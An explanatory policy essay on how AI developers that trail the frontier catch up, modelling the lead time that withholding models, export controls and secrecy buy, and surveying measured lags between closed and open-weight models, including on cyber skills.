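# How followers catch up in AI and shorten the lead that restrictions buy

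## Lead time, lag and the restrictions meant to create them

Companies and governments sometimes restrict artificial intelligence (AI) that they consider dangerous. A company may keep a new model from the public because the model is good at breaking into computer systems, or a government may bar the sale of advanced chips to a rival country. Other developers keep working, and some eventually reach the same capability. A restriction can give software makers time to repair weak points and public authorities time to prepare for attacks. The amount of time depends on how fast the other developers catch up.

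The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after someone else has shown it.

### How developers build a frontier model

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. After enough adjustments, the network can write software or answer chemistry questions, though nobody wrote rules for either task. The finished model is essentially a file of weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it.

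Training an AI system takes compute (the computation that specialised chips carry out), data, methods and skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that a large training run is also a sophisticated engineering problem, and that a developer with money and chips but no talented researchers may get little from it. Methods have also come to matter more. During 2025, progress came increasingly from post-training, the refinement of a model after its first bulk training, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

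The two main kinds of AI model release are closed and open-weight. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can filter the requests, watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outside researchers and poorer institutions gain a great deal from open weights, but the developer cannot recall them, and users can run them where nobody is watching. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that small teams can also strip out the safeguards cheaply. The paper also cites Meta's Llama model, which fell between the two kinds. Meta gave it only to researchers who asked for it, and within a week someone had leaked it online.

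### Kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is for a developer to withhold a model or release it in stages. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks. It gave the model to selected partners so that defenders could get ahead, according to *The Deferral Trap*, from the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise. Open-weight models can also be released in stages. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its weights, sets out such a policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). At each step, it chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and it helps defenders prepare before going further. A government could impose similar restrictions by law or treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

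A developer can instead offer a model but limit who may use it. An AI company can check its customers' identities, as banks do, and allow a verified virologist to use risky functions that are blocked for anonymous accounts. Governments can set such limits too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the limits on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, Miller reported in *Trump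 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Other restrictions apply to the inputs used to develop AI. Export controls on chips limit the compute that a follower can buy, and secrecy about model weights and the research ideas behind them limits what it can learn. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that companies can guard these secrets against terrorists and disloyal employees. But they consider security against a superpower implausible, because it would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

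These measures block different routes to the same capability. Refusing a rival access to a model does not stop the rival from training its own. Chip controls may slow that training, but they have little effect on a model whose weights are already on the internet. Bernardi and colleagues place all such measures at the start of a causal chain that runs from a capability's development, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then wider damage. They use "adaptation" for everything a society does at the later links. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train the staff to spot the emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. Restrictions give people time to adapt in these ways.

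### Lag and lead time bought

The lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a given follower reaching it. The lead time bought is the part of the lag that exists because of a restriction:

lead time bought = lag with the restriction − lag without it

Suppose a developer trains a model in January that can write working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The developer withholds the model, and a follower produces one with the same ability in July. If the follower would have needed five months even without the restriction, because it had to gather chips and train its own model, then the restriction added only one month of the six-month lead.

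It is also possible to underestimate a restriction's effect. A restriction looks like a failure when a follower arrives after only three months, but if the follower would otherwise have arrived after one month, the restriction tripled the time available. A restriction can even reduce that time if it provokes a rival to make a larger effort than the rival would otherwise have made.

Observers can measure the lag under a restriction, at least roughly, but they have to estimate what the lag would have been without it, either from similar capabilities that nobody restricted or from a theory of how followers catch up. Any figure for the lead time the restriction added therefore depends on that estimate.

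The lag for a given capability also depends on the follower. A well-funded company may train an equivalent model within months and keep it closed, while a criminal group with no training programme has to wait until somebody publishes suitable weights or sells access without checks. A restriction may therefore lengthen the lag for some followers and leave it unchanged for others.

### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

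In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies with frontier targets from those with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whatever models are best at the time, as in a rule that applies only to the largest training runs. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid, which remains just as dangerous after the frontier has moved on. A year earlier, Bernardi and colleagues had made much the same distinction between relative and absolute levels of capability. They warned that rules about an absolute level would in time have to cover a growing number of small developers, perhaps even individuals.

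Toner's reason is that once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply, even as the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising. She says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a good gaming chip in a laptop. Pilz and his co-authors give an early example from image recognition. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. That is a small task by present standards and is not evidence about exploits or pathogens, but the causes, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms, are general ones.

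Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinks every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective over time. For the same reason, she thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement. She considers it much more realistic to use them to limit how many countries or companies can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may need.

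If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, people can use the time before it does to prepare. Toner calls this the adaptation buffer, the limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still get ready. The buffer starts and ends at different points from the lag. It starts when the capability comes clearly into view, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available, which may be well after the first follower arrives. If tests had given three months' warning of the exploit-writing model in the example above, and the follower had published its weights on arrival in July, the buffer would have been nine months and the lag six.

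Developers and governments can lengthen the lead time by delaying a capability's wide availability, and forecasters can lengthen it by seeing the capability coming sooner. Toner judged that forecasters had already had such early warning of one biological threat. OpenAI had stated that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and she thought work on defences should begin then.

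### Nonproliferation, resilience and short delay

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue for nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, to limit what terrorists and small pariah states can do with AI, since threats may not deter them. They address competition between superpowers separately, through deterrence. Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence for each buyer, and the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled. Companies would guard their model weights and screen their users, and no single layer of protection would have to be perfect. They consider the public release of weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction potentially worse than theft by a rival superpower, because anyone could then use the weights and no one could take them back.

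One argument for controlling chips rests on a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes a model more capable, but it does not show that the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill stays the same from year to year. Toner objects that this requirement changes.

She also reads the three as wanting to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. In the April 2025 version of their paper, they make the more modest claim that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to strengthen society's defences. The remaining dispute is about how long governments should try to delay that spread and how much control over chips and software they should accept to do so.

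In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation more broadly. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that the cost is insignificant for a state, and that malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. Enforcement would have to become steadily harsher as training got cheaper. Even if enforcement worked, they add, a society that relied on keeping a capability scarce would have a single point of failure, because one leak of a model's weights could leave it exposed with no other defences ready. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For bioweapons this means controls on materials and equipment, which help whether or not the attacker used AI.

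They returned to the argument in May 2026 with a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, after the cyber capabilities of new models had made the matter urgent. They write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. But they allow that restricting access might help in the short run, and that government testing before release could give defenders time. They also acknowledge that their own remedy, resilience, is weak because it needs many agencies, firms and local bodies to act, and the US government has a poor record of organising such work. In the earlier essay, they accepted that nonproliferation might be necessary if AI became a superintelligence beyond human control, though they doubt this will happen.

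Toner stands between the two camps and favours limited, targeted delay. She values the current pattern, in which companies keep their newest models closed and open equivalents follow months or years later, but she is not confident that this delay will be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also does not offer the delay as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

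All of them would accept some delay, but they disagree about how much it is worth. If a restriction reliably delays followers by two years, a costly system of chip licences and access checks may be well worth it, but it would be hard to justify for three weeks. The value of a delay also depends on what defenders can do in that time. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can be above or below the acceptable level of risk, depending on how resilient society is when the model is released.

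### Whether the lead shrinks, holds or grows

Cheaper training helps both leaders and followers. Pilz and his co-authors distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets more performance for the same money. A follower can therefore reach last year's dangerous capability and still be as far as ever from the frontier. Pilz and his co-authors expect the largest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, and to widen their advantage where they raise spending faster than others or keep better algorithms to themselves. The advantage narrows when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing.

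The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) summarises work by researchers who expect broader convergence. In their models, each additional dollar of compute yields less improvement than the one before, so developers with modest budgets gradually approach the best. The disagreement is about how quickly those returns diminish.

Both arguments concern distance in performance, but anyone planning a defence needs to know when the follower will reach the capability. Suppose a follower, at its present pace, is twelve months from a restricted capability. That estimate holds only if its pace stays the same. The follower may speed up once it knows the capability is possible, reads how others achieved part of it, trains on a rival's outputs, hires a rival's staff or can get the same result for less money. It may slow down if chips run short or the leader keeps its methods secret. The time remaining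 can therefore shrink faster than the calendar advances, keep pace with it or even grow, depending on which influences are stronger for that capability and follower.

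## How to calculate a lead that shrinks

A follower may be behind because it has less money than the leader, has not yet learned what the leader knows, or has not yet succeeded in any of its attempts. Each reason requires a different calculation of how long a restriction will delay the follower. The models below are deliberately simple and use illustrative inputs. Some of these inputs come from published estimates, but none describes a particular restricted capability.

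### A cost that falls until the follower can pay

Suppose a capability costs C to develop when the leader first reaches it, and the cost then falls g-fold every year. If g is 3, a capability that first cost $300 million costs $100 million a year later and $33 million a year after that. The follower has a smaller budget, B, and trains its own model as soon as it can afford to. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ, and the follower arrives when this equals B. Solving for t gives the lag:

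lag in years = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

The formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm, gives the number of g-fold falls needed to bring the cost down to the follower's budget. A follower whose budget is a tenth of the original cost arrives after 2.1 years if g is 3, and after 0.9 years if g is 13.

Both values of g have some basis in data, but the lower one describes the compute needed to train a model and the higher one describes the price of running it. For the lower value, the blog post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* cites research by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given level fell about 3-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The post's own estimate for followers, which includes later stages of training, is 16- to 60-fold. For the higher value, Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other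 transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. A follower that has to train its own model faces a different cost, so 13 serves here only as an example of a fast decline.

Because the lag depends on a logarithm, large differences in budget produce moderate differences in time. A follower whose budget is a hundredth of the original cost waits twice as long as one whose budget is a tenth. At g = 3, the waits are 4.2 years and 2.1 years.

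If a restriction triples the follower's cost, perhaps because the follower has to buy smuggled chips, the lag grows by ln(3)/ln(g) years, which is 12 months at g = 3 and 5 months at g = 13. This added delay doesn't depend on B or C, so it is the same for rich and poor followers. The exception is a follower that could have paid the original cost on the first day, since its spare money absorbs some of the increase. To gain a full year at g = 13, a government would have to raise the follower's cost 13-fold. It could also try to slow the decline in cost. If g fell from 13 to 10, a follower with a budget of a tenth of the original cost would wait 12 months instead of 10.8.

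Followers' budgets also grow. If the budget rises h-fold a year, it meets the falling cost sooner, and the lag becomes ln(C/B)/ln(gh). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. The table assumes that the follower's budget starts at a tenth of the original cost and grows at that rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | Lag with a fixed budget | Added by tripling the cost | Lag with a budget growing 3.5-fold a year | Added by tripling the cost |
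|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25.2 months | 12.0 months | 11.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 13-fold | 10.8 months | 5.1 months | 7.2 months | 3.5 months |

At g = 3, growth in a follower's budget halves both the lag and the benefit of the restriction. Estimates of the time a restriction gains will therefore be too high if they ignore followers' investment.

### The access effect and the performance effect

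The falling-cost formula describes how long a follower takes to reach one fixed capability. During that time, the leader also gets more for its money. Pilz and colleagues represent these gains with a curve that relates a developer's spending on compute to the performance of the model it can train. The curve depends on how many computing operations the hardware provides per dollar and how much performance the algorithms get from those operations. When either improves, the whole curve shifts.

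The access effect is the curve's movement to the left, and the performance effect is its movement upwards. The access effect corresponds to g, the yearly gain in hardware multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithms. In the paper's image-recognition example, the compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months, and chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these rates imply that training cost falls 3.6-fold a year. Training cost actually fell about 3.8-fold a year from 2017 to 2021.

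Pilz and colleagues then imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each spending a constant amount over time. The large investor reaches a dangerous capability, X, first. If the company has a tenth of the investor's budget and the individual a thousandth, then at g = 3 the company reaches X 2.1 years after the investor, and the individual 6.3 years after. But by the time the company reaches X, the investor's budget buys ten times as much as it did at the start. The investor may by then have found a more dangerous capability, Y, which the company will need another 2.1 years to reach. Access to X keeps spreading, but the company stays 2.1 years behind the investor.

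Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before many less wealthy groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and expect it usually to be short. They argue that leaders can stay ahead, but this is little comfort to someone worried about X, because X becomes cheap just as soon. Staying ahead does help defenders who can use the leader's newer models, for example to find software flaws before attackers with X do.

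The lag in this example is constant because budgets are constant and everyone receives improvements at the same time. It grows if the leader's spending rises faster than the follower's. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Suppose an imaginary leader and follower had those growth rates, and the follower started with a tenth of the leader's budget. At g = 3, the follower would match the leader's present capability in 12.6 months. It would match the capability the leader reaches a year from now 14.1 months after the leader does. If the follower's budget grew faster than the leader's, each lag would be shorter than the last.

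Secrecy about methods also lengthens the lag. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If a follower receives every improvement six months late, its lag is six months longer but does not keep growing.

A performance ceiling narrows the leader's advantage in scores, but a ceiling above capability level X doesn't help the follower reach X any sooner. A plot of scores alone might therefore show the lead vanishing, even though defenders have as many months as before to prepare for X.

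The falling-cost model leaves out what a follower cannot quickly buy. A follower needs skilled engineers and time to assemble chips and run the training, so it would lag somewhat even with the leader's budget. The decline in cost also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slid steadily between those values, the first tenfold fall would take about seven months and the next nine or ten. Followers with nearly enough money would then catch up sooner than a constant 13-fold decline implies. If someone publishes a model's weights, the cost of obtaining the capability drops almost to nothing immediately.

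### Catch-up in proportion to the gap

Economists have long studied followers who lag because they lack knowledge. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that educated farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner because they can better judge which ones will be profitable. In their first model, the delay before adoption depended only on education, and more education shortened it. They were dissatisfied with this model, partly because the delay should also depend on how much profit the unused techniques offered. So they proposed that the techniques in use improve at a rate proportional to the gap between them and the best techniques known.

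The same idea can describe two AI developers on a common scale of capability. The leader advances at a points a year, the follower is G points behind, and the follower gains φG points a year by learning from the leader. The change in the gap is the leader's progress minus the follower's:

dG/dt = a − φG

The catch-up rate, φ, can be greater than 1. At φ = 3, the follower would close the whole gap in four months if it kept its initial speed and the leader made no progress, but the follower slows down as it has less left to learn.

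When the gap is small, the leader pulls away. When the gap is large, the follower learns so fast that it gains ground. The gap therefore settles where the two speeds are equal, at G = a/φ. To turn this distance into a lag, divide it by the leader's speed, which gives the time the leader took to cover it:

lag = (a/φ) / a = 1/φ

The lag settles at four months when φ = 3 and six months when φ = 2, regardless of the leader's speed, which cancels out of the calculation.

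The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient scale because it combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. With φ = 2, a follower would be 3 points behind a leader advancing by 6 points a year and 7 points behind one advancing by 14, which is a lag of six months in both cases. A widening gap in scores therefore doesn't prove that followers are taking longer to catch up.

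Measurements can also be misleading after the leader changes speed. If the leader suddenly accelerates from 6 to 14 points a year, the follower speeds up too, because it has more to learn. For several months, though, the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed at its slower pace, so its lag falls from six months to about 4.3 before returning to six. The gap in points grows throughout. An observer who stopped measuring before the lag returned to six months would report that the follower was getting better at catching up, although φ had not changed.

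If the leader pauses, a becomes zero and the gap decays as G₀e^(−φt), where G₀ is the gap at the start of the pause. At φ = 3, about 22% of the gap remains after six months and 5% after a year. At φ = 2, 37% remains after six months. The follower never fully catches up, because in this version it advances only by learning from the leader.

A restriction works here by lowering φ. If better secrecy cuts φ from 3 to 2, the lag eventually rises from four months to six. But the follower was already close behind when the restriction began, and the gap takes time to widen. If the leader imposes the secrecy on the day it reaches a dangerous capability, the follower reaches that capability 5.2 months later, a gain of only 1.2 months. The gain is the full two months for capabilities that the leader reaches much later.

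With a constant φ, the lag moves towards 1/φ. It shrinks if followers become better at learning from the leader, and grows if secrecy or a lack of equipment makes them worse at it. The leader's speed has no effect on this lag only if capability is measured on a scale where progress is steady. Nelson and Phelps instead assumed that technology grows by a constant percentage. If the leader's level doubles every year under that assumption, φ = 3 gives a lag of 3.6 months, and faster growth shortens it a little.

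*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) applies the same form of equation to a country whose firms import AI systems because the country cannot or will not build its own. The equation leaves out the follower's own research, which is an obvious gap when the follower is a rival developer.

### Adding the follower's own research

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two countries racing to develop AI, adds a term for the follower's own research. If that research adds r points a year, the gap obeys dG/dt = a − r − φG, and the lag settles at (1 − r/a)/φ. If φ is 3 and the follower's research is a fifth as fast as the leader's progress (a), the lag is 3.2 months. The lag now depends on the leader's speed. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower's research does not change, the lag rises to 3.6 months. If the leader slows to less than r, the follower eventually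 overtakes it.

The follower can also now catch a leader that has stopped completely. The time it needs is

catch-up time = ln(1 + φG₀/r) / φ

which comes to 6.4 months in the same example, twice the lag. The follower learns quickly at first, but near the end it has little left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. Gan's main example has the same pattern: a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's knowledge. These numbers rest on judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrative.

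Two followers with the same lag can therefore pose very different threats. Gan considers another follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it. This follower catches the halted leader in 4.4 months, because its research does not slow down as it gets closer. Knowing only that a follower is six months behind is not enough to tell whether it will catch up in a year or in less than five months.

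A lead measured in time can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Gan supposes that both countries agree to a pause but keep installing chips. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year before cheating, its larger stock of chips cuts that to 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, to 5.7 months. Tests of the two countries' models would show no change over those two years. This result requires compute to keep growing, and in Gan's calculations it doubles every six months. An agreement that also limited new chips would preserve more of the lead.

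Gan uses the model to compare ways of slowing a follower. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, which represents keeping algorithms secret, adds 2.9 months to the original twelve. Halving the growth of its research capacity, which represents hardware controls, adds 1.3 months, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. Secrecy has the largest effect in this comparison but is not necessarily the better policy, because Gan does not estimate how difficult or expensive each change would be. The ranking also depends on the assumption that most of the follower's progress comes from the leader, since secrecy would do little to slow a follower that copied little.

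### Several routes to the same capability

In the models so far, the follower progresses smoothly along a single path. In practice, it may obtain a capability through a leak, a theft, published weights, a recruit from the leading company or an independent discovery, and nobody can predict when any of these will happen.

Assume that each route has a constant yearly rate of success and that success on one has no bearing on the others. A rate of 1 means one success a year on average. If the rates add up to Λ, the probability that no route has succeeded after t years is e^(−Λt). The expected wait is the area under that curve:

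expected wait in years = 1/Λ

With four routes at a rate of 1 per year each, the expected wait is a quarter of a year, or three months. Closing one route raises it to four months, closing two to six, and closing three to twelve. The first closure adds one month and the third adds six. A government that judged each measure separately might abandon the first as a waste of effort and never see what the full set would have achieved.

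Some routes are probably faster than others. Suppose one has a rate of 3 per year and three others have rates that add up to 1 per year. The expected wait is again three months. Closing the fast route raises it to twelve months, but closing all three of the others raises it only to four. It is therefore worth finding out which route is fastest before dividing up the effort.

The actual wait can also be much shorter or longer than the average. If defenders need three months to repair their systems, an average wait of three months gives them only a 37% chance of having enough time. Closing one of the four equal routes raises that chance to 47%, and closing three raises it to 78%.

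With constant rates, past failures do not bring success any closer, so if three months pass and nobody has succeeded, the expected remaining wait is still three months. The lead shrinks only if the rates rise. They may rise because methods leak out gradually, or because falling costs bring in more developers, each with its own routes. If the combined rate grows from 1 to 4 per year over one year and does not fall again, the expected wait from that point is at most three months, even if nobody succeeded during that year. If routes close or followers give up, the rates fall and the lead grows.

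The rate may also depend on how far behind the follower is. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) models successful innovations as arriving at random, but more often in regions that lag behind, because a larger technology gap offers more profitable opportunities for imitation. A lagging AI developer might likewise try harder or find more to copy. Its advances would still come at unpredictable times, but on average it would behave more like the follower that Nelson and Phelps described.

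The most doubtful assumption is that the routes are independent. If one route is closed and a follower moves its staff and money to the other three, their rates will rise. If each rises from 1 to 1⅓, the combined rate returns to 4 and the restriction adds nothing to the lead. A chip shortage could instead slow several routes at once, because stolen methods are of little use to a developer that cannot train with them.

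Some routes that look separate are steps a follower must complete one after another. If a follower needs both a leaked method and chips, and can start looking for chips only once it has the method, two average waits of three months add up to an average of six. Blocking either step blocks the whole route. The formula also allows a follower to succeed on the first day, which is possible for a theft but not for a training run that takes months.

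### What a six-month lag implies after three months

These models can give the same average lag but different predictions about what happens next. Suppose a follower is normally six months behind, and the leader reached a dangerous capability three months ago.

If the follower is waiting for costs to fall, it has three months to go if they keep falling 3-fold a year, and about 1.3 months if the decline speeds up to 13-fold a year. If the follower is learning from the leader at φ = 2, it also has three months to go. A rise in φ to 3 would cut this to 2.2 months. If the leader paused and the follower had no research of its own, the remaining time would lengthen to 4.2 months because there would be less to learn from. If the follower depends on random routes with a combined rate of 2 a year, the expected wait is still six months, as it was on the first day.

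Records of past lags can help tell these cases apart. If money is the obstacle, each tenfold drop in a follower's budget should add roughly the same delay. If followers mainly learn from the leader, their lag should return to about its earlier length after the frontier speeds up. If followers catch up by random routes, their lags should vary widely. With an average lag of six months, about 15% of followers would arrive within the first month and 14% would take more than a year.

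## How far behind followers are, and how the lag is measured

Most published measurements of the lag compare the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the best closed models, most of them American. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 run from less than two months to about ten. They vary partly because the lag differs from one skill to another, and partly because of how analysts convert test scores into time.

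### Matching a score to a date

To measure a lag, an analyst tests the follower's model, finds when a frontier model first reached the same score, and counts the time from that date to the follower's release. But companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely a frontier model with exactly the same score.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's ECI, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its lag is 8.4 months if measured from GPT-5's release and 5.0 months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. A straight line between those two models gives 6.8 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) prefers to fit a trend line to each group of models and measure the distance between the lines. This uses more of the data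 but can hide a sudden change of pace.

The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and the much newer GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI accounts for this by randomly resampling its benchmark results and recalculating every model's score each time. It treats a follower as having caught up with an older model if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under that generous rule, the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Requiring the follower's best estimate to be higher than the older model's raises the average to six months.

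All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the frontier was as capable as the follower is today. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, US government testers found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The frontier had advanced by then, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been out for a week. In June, people could only forecast the forward-looking lag, which was the time an open-weight model would need to match Fable 5.

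The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ a good deal. In July 2026, scaling01 put Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, about five months behind on the ECI, but projected that Chinese developers would take roughly 9 to 11 months to match the strongest American model of that April. Anyone deciding whether to withhold a model needs the forward-looking figure. The backward-looking figure is a reasonable substitute only while followers keep catching up at the same speed.

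### Counting crossings and combining tests

An analyst can measure several lags on one benchmark by comparing when closed and open-weight models first reach different scores. Suppose the analyst sets a threshold at every five percentage points. One closed model first passes 60% in January, another first passes 65% in March, and an open-weight model passes both thresholds in July. The lag is six months at 60% and four months at 65%. Repeating this over many benchmarks gives enough data to plot the lag over time.

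The method depends on someone having tested the right models. If nobody tested the first open-weight model that could have passed 65%, the lag looks too long. One strong new model may pass many levels at once, so a hundred crossings can provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Levels that no follower has reached yet have no completed lag to measure. If the analyst dates each lag by the leader's release, recent lags therefore look short, because only the quick catch-ups have finished. Dating lags by the follower's arrival avoids this.

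A combined index puts all the tests on one scale. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. CAISI then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The ECI uses a similar method but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.

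A gap in percentage points is a poor guide to time because the same difference in ability produces different gaps on different tasks. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI scored the model at 800 on such a scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. A difference of 400 points means tenfold better odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, the gap is only 9 percentage points. CAISI's results had the same pattern, with V4 Pro 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 34 behind on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language.

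A large gap in points can also mean a short lag if scores are rising quickly. On a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At the average pace of that rise, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 36 percentage points.

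A combined index treats capability as one quantity. A follower that is excellent at coding but weak at abstract reasoning gets a middling score, and the lag estimated from that score may be wrong for both skills.

### Estimates of general capability

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini.

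Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of four months is slightly higher than its earlier one, but the lag may not have changed, because the new figure lies well inside the earlier interval and the method was different. For the first estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, then averaged the time between the two lines across score levels. For the second, it measured how long ago closed models had first reached the best open-weight model's level, for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Under the second method, the lag grows by a day for each day without a stronger open-weight release.

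CAISI's estimates of the lag are longer. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The comparison used 16 benchmarks and 35 models and gave equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI added that Chinese models had tended to trail American ones by roughly eight months. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model to GPT-5.2, for an overall lag of six months. The two evaluations used somewhat different tests, and two models are not enough to establish that the lag fell.

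The most recent general measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

These figures exclude rival companies that keep their models closed, and such companies may be much closer to the leader. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model just below them (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Open-weight models are the more useful comparison for estimating when a capability will be available to everyone.

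### Estimates for cyberattacks

The most relevant evidence for restrictions on hacking ability comes from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives a lag of four to seven months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

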